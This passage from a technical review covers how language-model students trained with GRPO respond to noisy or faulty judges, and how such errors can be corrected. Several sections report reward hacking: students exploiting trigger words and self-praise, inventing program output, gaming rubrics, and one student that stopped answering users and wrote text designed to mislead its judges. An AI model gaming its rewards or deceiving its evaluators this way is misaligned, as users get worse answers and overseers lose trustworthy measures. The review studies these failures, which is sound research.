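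Lv and colleagues, as summarized by Gupta and Joshi, flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, so that for those questions every wrong rollout earned a reward and no correct one did. J is −1 on the flipped questions and +1 on the others, which averages 0.2. The student, Qwen2.5-7B, still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without flipping. When half the questions were flipped, making the average J zero, the student did not learn.

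Most of that rise probably had little to do with reasoning. *SwS* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the same untrained model at 63.0% on the same test, so the 4.82% probably reflects a student that had not yet learned the required answer format. Measured from 63.0%, the correct rewards added about 13 points and the partly flipped rewards about 9. On this baseline, the noise removed nearly a third of the gain, still a modest loss for a signal that was wrong 40% of the time.

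The choice of student can matter as much as J. When Lv and colleagues flipped the verdicts on 30% of questions while training Llama-3.1-8B, the model's performance collapsed, although an average J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also reports that whole-group errors do little harm to the student's learning. According to Gupta and Joshi, flipping the rewards of up to 15% of groups kept the student's best validation score within 2 points of its noise-free score. Flipping the rewards of 10% of individual rollouts lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points, even though the average J was higher (0.8 against 0.7).

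A likely reason is that GRPO gives every rollout an advantage of zero when the whole group receives the same reward. If all eight rollouts are wrong, flipping the whole group's verdicts rewards all of them, and the advantages stay at zero. Flipping individual verdicts at a 10% rate gives at least one of the eight an undeserved reward 57% of the time, and if exactly one is rewarded, its advantage is +2.65. A real student trains on these errors one at a time, while the formula for J averages over them.

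The study's runs with Llama 3.1 8B do not show whether other model families tolerate noise equally well. The student's best score was 0.658 without noise and 0.643 to 0.678 with it, but the researchers trained it only once at each noise level. Scores also fell well below their peaks by the end of training, with or without noise.

The same study also tested verdicts supplied by a model. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the student stopped improving, and its best score was 0.704. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the student reached 0.871. Randomly flipping verdicts had lowered the student's score far less than using the smaller judge did, so that judge's errors were either much more frequent or of a more harmful kind.

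Gupta and Joshi report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, for which J is zero, raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. This seems to contradict the theory, but the gains mostly did not appear in other model families. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had seen the test during its original training. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

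To check, the researchers built a new set of arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady improvement on these problems, random or incorrect rewards produced little or none, and inverted rewards caused a rapid collapse. The theory predicts this pattern. Competing explanations include a bias in the training algorithm, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. Results for Qwen models on MATH-500, including those of Lv and colleagues, may make noisy rewards look more effective than they are.

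### Whether the student catches up in the end

Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors only slow the student's learning. In their equation, the probability of a wrong solution keeps falling towards zero whenever J is positive, so a student with a poor judge eventually reaches the same accuracy as one with a perfect judge. Their experiments could not confirm this because they stopped after 1,410 steps, when the student trained at a J of 0.7 was still 2.2 points behind. The researchers remain agnostic about where the curves would have ended.

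El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove the opposite for a slightly different training method. Many developers help keep training stable by adding a penalty that grows as the student's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. They usually measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities. A number β sets the strength of the penalty.

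With such a penalty, the student settles where the push from the reward equals the pull back towards the starting model. Wrong verdicts weaken only the push, so the student settles closer to where it began. The proof, which covers GRPO with a fixed β and a positive J, also shows that the student still ends up better than it started.

The effect is easiest to calculate for Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by σ. If a student starts out solving a problem with probability $p_0$, then under the penalty its final probability $p^*$ satisfies

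$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{J/\beta}$$

Suppose the student starts at 25% and the penalty β is 0.25. With a perfect judge it settles at 95%, and with a judge whose J is 0.5 it settles at 71%. More training would not close the gap. If β is only 0.05, both students end above 99.9%. The proof therefore shows that there is a loss, but the penalty determines whether it is large or negligible.

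The two results are compatible because Rad and colleagues reach their main conclusion with no penalty. When they add a penalty to their equations, they also find an end point that depends on J and approaches perfection as the penalty shrinks. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two studies in the same way.

In practice, developers stop training long before either limit, and the losses by then can be large. El Mansouri and colleagues flipped rewards at random for several small students trained with Dr. GRPO:

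| Student and test | No errors | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

At a J of 0.3, one student lost 0.2 points and another lost 27. Neither theory explains why models differ this much. It is also unclear how much of the loss comes from the KL penalty. The researchers trained for a fixed number of passes through the data and left out clipping, a standard limit on how much one update can change a token's probability. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring clipping in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points. Separating these causes would require training students until they stop improving, with and without the penalty.

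### When errors depend on the problem

Real judges tend to fail on particular problems rather than at random, so two judges with similar error rates can have very different effects on the student.

El Mansouri and colleagues also trained students on the verdicts of two reward models (models trained to score answers) that were much larger than the students. The first, with 8 billion parameters, accepted 21.6% of wrong solutions and rejected 32.4% of correct ones, for a J of 0.46. The second, AceMath-7B-RM, had a J of 0.59. In theory, AceMath's higher J should have produced better students, but the students trained with the first model did better. Llama-3.2-1B reached 64.0% with the first model and 52.5% with AceMath, while Qwen3-0.6B reached 72.6% with the first model and 70.9% with AceMath.

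The first judge also did much less harm than random errors at nearly the same rates. When the researchers randomly accepted 20% of wrong solutions and rejected 30% of correct ones, Llama-3.2-1B reached only 53.0%, 11 points lower than with the real judge. One possible reason is that the judges' error rates were estimated on artificially corrupted answers, not on the student's own mistakes. Another is that the judge made its errors on problems where they mattered less.

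Errors that follow the problem can also be worse than their average suggests. As an illustration, suppose a teacher writes answer keys for 100 problems and gets 80 right. On the other 20, a quarter of the student's wrong rollouts happen to match the teacher's wrong key. On the first 80 problems, every correct rollout earns a reward and no wrong one does, so J is 1. On the other 20, no correct rollout earns a reward and 25% of the wrong ones do, so J is −0.25. The mean is

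$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-0.25) = 0.75$$

The student would improve on 80 problems and get worse on 20, though a developer who saw only the mean would expect slightly slower learning. Suppose the student writes 16 rollouts for one of those 20 problems, and 4 are correct, while 3 of the 12 wrong ones match the key. Those three get an advantage of +2.08, and the other 13, including all the correct ones, get −0.48. As the student learns to give the teacher's answer, more of its wrong rollouts match the key, and J on that problem falls from −0.25 towards −1. Extra training helps a student overcome random errors, but it would make this decline worse.

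The illustration, like the equation, treats each problem separately. A real student uses the same parameters for every problem, so what it learns from the 80 correct keys may also help it on the other 20 problems. Two sets of experiments show that whether this is enough to offset the wrong keys depends on the errors.

### Wrong keys that match the student's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied a particularly bad case, in which the wrong keys are the student's own mistakes. Earlier work had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own wrong answers as keys and found that it learned almost as well as with correct ones. But as noted above, 16.4% of those supposedly wrong answers were right. Zhu and Kang removed the correct answers using GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 and manual checks, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

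After training on these problems, the student scored lower than after training on correct keys, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another competition. It did no better than a student rewarded just for putting its final answer in a box. The drop in score grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Several improved versions of GRPO, including one designed to correct for noise, did not help.

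The problem was not visible in the training reward. The student's average reward was 149% higher with the wrong answer keys than with the correct ones, because it already tended to give those wrong answers and soon gave them more often. Its answers also became less varied. When Zhu and Kang allowed several attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right, the student solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than before training.

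Although J was negative on every problem where the student could produce the wrong key, the student did not collapse completely and still did better with a single attempt than before training. A plausible explanation is that learning to present an answer properly helps on every problem, while learning a particular wrong answer mostly affects the problem it belongs to.

The experiment probably overstates the effect of a stronger teacher's errors. A different model would make some mistakes that the student would never make, so fewer of its wrong answer keys would match the student's answers. The overstatement would probably be smaller if the teacher and student came from the same checkpoint.

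Human errors can have similar effects. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 62% of them. Training on the original examples made five models 5 to 12% less accurate than training on the corrected ones. They argue that we can learn little about such cases from studies like that of Lv and colleagues, because those studies flip rewards at random, while real checkers usually make the same mistake every time.

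### Wrong keys the student never produces

A wrong answer key can mislead the student only if the student sometimes gives that answer. Otherwise, all its rollouts get zero reward and it learns nothing from the problem. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong key active if the student can produce it and inactive if it can't.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 competition problems and replaced some of the answer keys. Inactive keys were strings that the student was very unlikely to write, while active keys were wrong answers from the student's current rollouts. No stronger model supplied the errors. Before training, the student averaged 24.8% on six mathematics tests and 27.7% on three tests of science and general knowledge.

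| Share of keys that were wrong | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other tests, inactive | Other tests, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% | 57.2% | 49.1% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% | 51.8% | 25.8% |

Inactive keys reduced accuracy, but the student still improved a great deal even when 90% of the keys were inactive. With 90% active keys, it ended up worse than it began. At 50%, the student's scores with the two kinds of keys differed by less than a point in mathematics and by 8 points on the other tests, so anyone looking only at mathematics would have missed much of the harm. Gupta and Joshi report a similar result from Cai and colleagues, in which the score of a student trained on faulty rewards fell from 73.9% to 43.9% on a set of school science questions.

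Wrong keys can harm the student even when they aren't common mistakes. Zhu and Kang also used random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 as keys, and their student finished 6.7 to 27.8% below its starting accuracy, far worse than when the keys were its own wrong answers. This is possibly because the student occasionally matches a random number by accident. In a group of 16, a single match gets an advantage of +3.87, so training strongly reinforces whatever careless reasoning or guess produced it.

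How a developer chooses problems affects which kind of wrong answer key remains. Liang and colleagues had language models write new mathematics problems and strong reasoning models write the keys. They used Skywork-OR1-Math-7B for students of up to 7 billion parameters and QwQ-32B for a student of 32 billion. They kept a problem only if at least half of the reasoning model's answers agreed. They then tested the student on the remaining problems and kept those where the share of its answers matching the key fell within a target range, such as 25 to 75%.

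The second filter requires the student to match the key fairly often, so it removes inactive keys but not active ones. A wrong key that the student matches a quarter of the time misleads it. Agreement among the teacher's answers cannot rule out such keys, because a model may repeat the same mistake. Still, adding 40,000 of these problems raised the 7-billion-parameter student's average score from 46.7% to 56.7%, compared with continued training on the original problems for the same number of steps. The harm from wrong keys, if any, was much smaller than the benefit of more problems aimed at the student's weaknesses.

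### Replacing wrong keys during training

The student may find the right answer to a problem even when its answer key is wrong. Yang and colleagues tracked the student's most common answer to each problem in a run where half the keys were wrong. Early in training, this answer became more accurate at about the same pace on problems with correct and wrong keys. Later, accuracy on the problems with wrong keys fell behind. They attribute the early progress to shared parameters, which let skills learned from the correct keys carry over to the other problems before the wrong keys have much effect.

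Their remedy, Online Label Refinement, uses this period. After the first few passes through the data, it replaces a problem's key with the student's most common answer. It does this only if the share of rollouts giving the most common answer has been rising from one pass to the next and the current most common answer is also the most common over the run so far. If the key is 1/5 but the student increasingly settles on 1/3, the new key would be 1/3.

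With half the keys wrong, the method raised the mathematics average from 36.1% to 44.9% for inactive keys and from 35.5% to 41.9% for active ones. More than 90% of the answers it selected were correct. In a larger run with 4,000 problems, the average rose 5.6 points for inactive keys and 3.6 for active ones. With 90% active keys, it rose only from 21.7% to 25.1%, barely above the student's starting point.

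The proof behind the method assumes that the student starts out more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong one in the key. This assumption may not hold on the problems where a teacher would be most useful. The method works best when the student does not share the teacher's error. If both tend towards the same wrong answer, the student's most common answer agrees with the key, and the method changes nothing. The method can also replace a correct key with a wrong one if the student grows steadily more confident in a mistake.

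### How accurate a judge has to be

Some wrong verdicts have almost no effect on what the student learns. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained a student with the faulty MBPP programming tests mentioned earlier. The tests' errors raised its training reward by 8.37 points but changed its accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. The number of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps, so the student apparently did not learn to exploit the gaps in the tests.

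Training with real judges can also harm the student even when the judges are right most of the time. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the student worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The result doesn't show what happens between those two levels.

If half the solutions used to test those judges were correct, 81% accuracy would mean a J of 0.62. In the experiments by Rad and colleagues, a student still improved when J was only 0.3. The difference suggests that the judges' mistakes were concentrated on particular problems or kinds of solution. A judge's average accuracy or average J is therefore not enough to show that training on its verdicts is safe.

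## Students that learn to exploit a teacher's errors

A student can't learn to exploit false positives that occur at random. If a judge accepts one wrong solution in ten by chance, every kind of wrong solution is equally likely to be rewarded. Consistent false positives are exploitable because they depend on something in the solution itself, such as a phrase, a layout or a confident tone. Once the student happens upon such a feature, it can repeat the feature and get the reward every time.

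Suppose a checker is perfect except that it accepts any solution showing a certain habit, and the habit appears in 5% of the student's rollouts, equally often in right and wrong ones. The checker's false positive rate is 5% and its J (true positive rate minus false positive rate) is 0.95, so the theory of random errors predicts almost no harm. But if the student solves a fifth of its problems, rollouts without the habit are rewarded a fifth of the time and rollouts with it are always rewarded, so training makes the habit more common. Once the habit appears in 90% of rollouts, the same checker accepts 90% of wrong solutions and its J is 0.10.

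Gupta and Joshi call a consistent false positive exploitable when the student can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

### Errors built into an arithmetic checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always compute correctly. No stronger model supplied the reward. The researchers built one error at a time into the checker, trained each student (Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B) for 500 steps and tested it on 500 new sums.

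| Error built into the checker | Qwen's accuracy | OLMo's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

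Egashira and colleagues distinguish four outcomes. Training is ideal if the checker's error rates stay near zero. It is delayed if the student learns more slowly but reaches a similar final accuracy, which they report for random errors and consistent false negatives. It plateaus if accuracy rises but stops short of that level, and it collapses if accuracy eventually falls. However, students trained with random errors do not always reach a similar final accuracy. When the checker rejected half of all correct answers at random, OLMo finished at 80.0%, more than 13 points below its result with an accurate checker.

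Consistent false negatives do less harm because the student can learn to avoid them. In one extreme run, the checker rejected every answer written in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

Consistent false positives can stop learning. With the checker that accepted approximate answers, nearly every rollout earned a reward by about step 50. In most groups, all rollouts then had the same reward and provided no training signal, so the student had little incentive to become more exact.

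The checker's error rate at the start did not predict how much it harmed the students. In another test, the researchers halved the range of wrong answers the checker accepted, leaving only those above or only those below the right answer. This checker made fewer errors at first, but the students did worse, especially OLMo. Students probably learn from a one-sided error to overestimate or underestimate every time.

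### Why one word caused a plateau and another a collapse

Either "Certainly" or "python" makes any rollout pass, but the students responded to the two errors very differently. With "Certainly", they learned to open with that word and then did the arithmetic much as before, mostly correctly. With "python", training reinforced a whole way of answering along with the word, and the students learned to write something like a computer program. They couldn't run it, so they made up the output. For the sum above, one such rollout gave about −33, while the right answer is 79.637.

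Egashira and colleagues found that two factors largely predict the outcome. One is how often the student already shows the behavior before training. The other, which they call conditional advantage, is how well the behavior goes with actually solving the problem:

$$C = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} A_i^*$$

Here $S$ is the set of rollouts that show the behavior, and $A_i^*$ is the advantage rollout $i$ would get from an accurate checker. The formula does not use the faulty checker's rewards. In the babysitting example, the two correct rollouts each had an advantage of +1.73, and the six wrong ones each had −0.58. C would be +0.58 if the behavior appeared in one correct and one wrong rollout, and −0.58 if it appeared only in wrong ones.

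To test the idea, the researchers trained models with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers, one phrase per run. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Phrase the checker always accepts | Share of rollouts containing it at the start | C | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
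| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases with a positive C led to a plateau even when they were fairly rare, because they spread along with correct solutions. Of the two phrases with a negative C, "Reason step by" was common enough for its undeserved rewards to dominate training, and the student ended up repeating its instructions instead of solving the problem. The other, "Let me verify", was rarer and faded as the student learned to solve the sums. All 51 phrases appeared in 5 to 15% of rollouts at the start, so the experiment covers only a narrow range of frequencies.

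### Which errors students find

A real judge has many weaknesses, and the student can exploit only those that its own rollouts run into. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a simple product. If a training step has $N$ rollouts, the student produces a certain kind of wrong response with probability $p$, and the judge accepts it with probability $f$, then

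$$\text{undeserved rewards per step} = N\,p\,f$$

In a step of 256 rollouts, a response that the student writes 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about six undeserved rewards. A response that the student writes only 0.3% of the time earns fewer than one, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

Language models used as judges sometimes accept responses that contain no solution. Lyu and colleagues tested 14 known kinds of these responses on judges with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters, which compared answers with an answer key. The 1.5-billion-parameter student almost never produced such responses by itself (19 times in 174,760 attempts), so the researchers added examples to its fine-tuning data in varying amounts. The student learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the kind of response it exploited first had the highest product of two rates: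 how often the student produced it and how often the judge accepted it. That kind had the highest acceptance rate in only six of those runs.

All 12 cases involved hard problems, which the student had initially solved only once or twice in eight attempts. When correct rollouts are rare, an undeserved reward gets a larger advantage, here about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. The student never exploited the judge in the three runs without added examples, or in any run with xVerify-0.5B-I, a small model trained specifically to compare answers.

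Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter student using scores from a stronger 27-billion-parameter judge. They added a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a particular layout or self-praise. They tested four features on two sets of open-ended tasks, and the student learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations, starting between training steps 68 and 478.

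The student generally found a feature sooner if it already tended to appear in good answers. Self-praise appeared more often in poor answers, and on both sets of tasks the student was slowest to exploit it, but it did the most damage. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, the student scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. This fits the arithmetic results, in that a rewarded behavior that conflicts with good work is harder to discover but does more harm than one that accompanies it. There was only one run per combination, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

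Students did not always exploit the checker's errors in the arithmetic experiments. An instruction-tuned student that never wrote "python" learned as if the checker were accurate. When the word triggered acceptance only half the time, the original two students also stopped exploiting it, probably because correct solutions always earned the reward. Once a student was right more than half the time, trying to solve the problem earned the reward more often than writing "python" did. A student also did not learn to exploit the naturally occurring errors in the MBPP programming tests described earlier.

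A single run without exploitation is weak evidence that a judge is safe. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which five of ten runs with the same kind of judge collapsed.

### Larger judges and school mathematics

Most of the errors so far were ones that researchers had built into the checker or planted in the student. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used ordinary language models as judges and left their errors alone. Students with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters solved GSM8K problems, and a judge, usually a larger model, said whether each solution was correct. The judges had no answer key and gave their verdicts without reasoning first. After 150 steps, the judges accepted more solutions, but the students were no better at mathematics:

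| Student | Judge | Solutions accepted, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

Wang also trained both students with correct rewards. The larger student gained 5.4 points, so its lack of progress with the judges was due to their verdicts. The smaller student made no detectable gain even with correct rewards, so the judges' verdicts don't explain its failure to improve, though they probably explain why it got worse.

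Within a model family, students fooled larger judges less often, but judge size predicted this poorly across families. As the smaller student trained, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge went from accepting 16% of wrong solutions to accepting 47%, the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge from 28% to 76%, and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge from 27% to 89%. A developer who measured these rates only before training would have badly underestimated them.

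The solutions that fooled the judges mostly looked like ordinary mistakes. In one, the student reasoned correctly until the last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted the solution.

These results are more discouraging than those of Shen and colleagues, whose much smaller student learned school mathematics from a judge that had no answer key. That student wrote short programs and had a judge 64 times its size, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to tell what caused the different results.

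Wrong answers that a student learns to write for one judge can also fool other judges. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studies models trained on their own verdicts, with no stronger teacher. The wrong answers they learned to write fooled models from other families and models with up to 14 billion parameters. Even a strict panel of models from three families accepted 55% of these answers.

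### A weaker student that deceived stronger judges

The clearest case of a weak student deceiving a much stronger judge comes from open-ended tasks. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality, or gold judge. It scored about 164,000 answers to general requests on a scale of 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce these scores, then used these smaller judges to reward the students. The gold judge did not reward the students directly, but it scored their answers to 1,000 new requests throughout training.

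Students trained with the smaller judges that gave a score immediately eventually earned close to the maximum reward, but their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell. This happened with judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the decline, but did not prevent it.

Other judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then reasoned before giving each score. Students trained with these judges scored very well with the gold judge too. Their scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. The researchers inspected 100 answers from one of these students, Llama-3.1-8B, and in all of them it had stopped doing what users asked and was writing text designed to mislead the judge.

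Llama-3.1-8B has about a fifteenth as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b and learned from a judge with only 4 billion. Its answers also deceived GPT-4.1, which played no part in training. On the creative writing section of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, the student scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times but failed to prevent the deception. The two Qwen students scored lower on this benchmark, so not every student finds a deception that works so widely.

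A judge's agreement with the gold judge before training did not predict these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Imitating the gold judge's reasoning seems to have mattered more. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without this step, the gold judge's scores for the students again fell. Imitation may have mattered because the judges copied the gold judge's weaknesses along with its standards, so a student that learned to fool one of them could also fool the gold judge.

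A developer relying on the gold judge's scores would have concluded that reasoning judges had solved the problem. So a stronger model is not a safe evaluator of a student if the judge that trained the student learned from that same model.

The study's tasks had no single right answer, which limits what its results imply for reasoning. On a mathematics problem, a program that checks final answers against a key would not reward a response that did not attempt the problem. Both exploited judges also date from 2025, and newer models may be harder to exploit.

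### Faulty judges and faulty rubrics

For open-ended tasks, developers often break quality down into a list of criteria, called a rubric. A judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A student can then exploit either the judge's mistakes or gaps in the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates these two kinds of exploitation.

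They trained a 7-billion-parameter student on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 steps, they checked the criteria that the judge had newly credited and counted a credit as wrong if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

| Judge used in training | Newly credited criteria that were wrong, medicine | Newly credited criteria that were wrong, science |
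|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

Before the student was trained, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all the medical criteria it judged. The share was much higher among new credits, which reflect what the student was learning. Students with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters exploited this judge to a similar degree.

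Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied the required point without stating it, or covered the right topic without making the specific claim.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) found the same divergence with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger evaluator. On difficult medical questions, the score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. Ignoring a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single criterion was always rewarded, generally reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

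A stronger judge did not fix the other problem, which was that the rubric was incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three frontier models compare answers from the student trained with the strong medical judge with answers from the original model. The models preferred the trained student on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained student's answers were 1.07 points more complete but 0.85 less accurate and 2.91 less concise. The strong judge mostly applied the criteria as written, but they did not cover everything that makes an answer good.

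About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria for what an answer should contain, and less than 9% to criteria for whether its claims were true or it avoided something undesirable. During training, the share of the first kind of criteria that the student met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The student's answers grew longer and contained more false claims. This does not prove that the imbalance caused the decline, since the researchers did not train a student on a more balanced rubric.

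## Correcting and checking a teacher's verdicts

A developer can compensate for a judge's mistakes by measuring its false positive and false negative rates and adjusting every reward accordingly. This method needs only those two numbers, but it does not identify which verdicts are wrong. Alternatively, the developer can gather more evidence about individual verdicts, from a program, another model or a person, and overturn those that look wrong.

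### Adjusting rewards for known error rates

El Mansouri and colleagues adapted a 2013 method for training classifiers on mislabeled data. If $F$ is the judge's false positive rate and $N$ its false negative rate, they replace the verdict $r$ (1 for accept, 0 for reject) with a debiased reward:

$$\hat r = \frac{r - F}{1 - F - N}$$

The denominator is J = 1 − $F$ − $N$. The 8-billion-parameter reward model in the experiments had $F$ = 0.216 and $N$ = 0.324, so J was 0.46. An accepted solution therefore counts as (1 − 0.216)/0.46 = 1.70, and a rejected one as −0.216/0.46 = −0.47.

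With these values, the average reward comes out right. The judge accepts a correct solution 67.6% of the time and a wrong one 21.6% of the time, so the averages are

$$\text{correct: } 0.676 \times 1.70 + 0.324 \times (-0.47) = 1$$

$$\text{wrong: } 0.216 \times 1.70 + 0.784 \times (-0.47) = 0$$

A perfect judge would give exactly these rewards. Individual rewards are no more accurate than before, and a wrong solution that the judge accepts now gets 1.70 instead of 1. The method relies on errors cancelling out over many rollouts.

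### Why GRPO cancels the correction

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which undoes any change that shifts or scales all the rewards together. Suppose the judge accepts three of eight rollouts. With ordinary rewards, each accepted rollout gets an advantage of +1.29. With debiased rewards, each accepted rollout has a reward of 1.70, the average is 0.35, and the standard deviation is 1.05, so the advantage is (1.70 − 0.35)/1.05, again +1.29.

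El Mansouri and colleagues restore the correction by dividing by a different number. The debiased rewards vary partly because some solutions are better than others and partly because the judge errs at random. They estimate the second part from the error rates and subtract it:

$$Z = \text{var}(\hat r) - \frac{\bar r\,N(1-N) + (1-\bar r)\,F(1-F)}{J^2}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average debiased reward, and $\sqrt{Z}$ replaces the standard deviation. On average, $Z$ equals the variance that a perfect judge's rewards would have.

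The estimate can be far off in a small group, and the researchers used five rollouts per problem. The true variance of rewards that are all 0 or 1 must lie between 0 and 0.25, but with the error rates above, $Z$ is 0.52 if the judge accepts two of the five rollouts and −0.15 if it accepts four. The researchers replace negative estimates with a small positive constant, which then sets the size of the update for those groups.

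Dr. GRPO avoids this problem because it does not divide by the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the debiased reward then gives the same average update as a perfect judge, if the error rates are correct.

### Whether a larger step would do the same

With Dr. GRPO and a single pair of error rates for the whole dataset, the correction is simpler than it looks. Subtracting the group's average removes $F$ from the formula, which leaves

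$$\hat r_i - \text{mean}(\hat r) = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{J}$$

The correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which is 2.17 for the judge above. It does not change which rollouts training favors or how much weight one problem gets relative to another.

Multiplying the advantages by 1/J is equivalent to taking steps 1/J times as large while multiplying β, the strength of the KL penalty, by J. El Mansouri and colleagues used AdamW, an optimizer that scales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying the gradients by a constant barely changes its steps. The correction's main effect is therefore to weaken the KL penalty. For this judge, lowering β from 0.01 to 0.0046 should have nearly the same effect without a new formula, though the researchers did not run that comparison.

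It is also unclear why a weaker penalty would help much. At a β of 0.01, the formula for final accuracy under Dr. GRPO already gives more than 99.9% for a student that starts at 25%, with or without the correction. Any benefit would have to come from how the student learns before it gets near that limit.

Another way to try to compensate for a weak signal is to generate more rollouts. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests this by using GRPO to train students with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, adding artificial errors to the rewards and varying the number of rollouts per problem. The errors still lowered accuracy even with substantially more computation.

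### How much the correction has helped

El Mansouri and colleagues tested the correction with the two larger reward models described earlier. All four of these results are for Dr. GRPO on GSM8K:

| Student | Reward model | Factor (1/J) | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 1.70 | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8-billion-parameter model | 2.17 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
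| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 1.70 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8-billion-parameter model | 2.17 | 72.6% | 74.9% |

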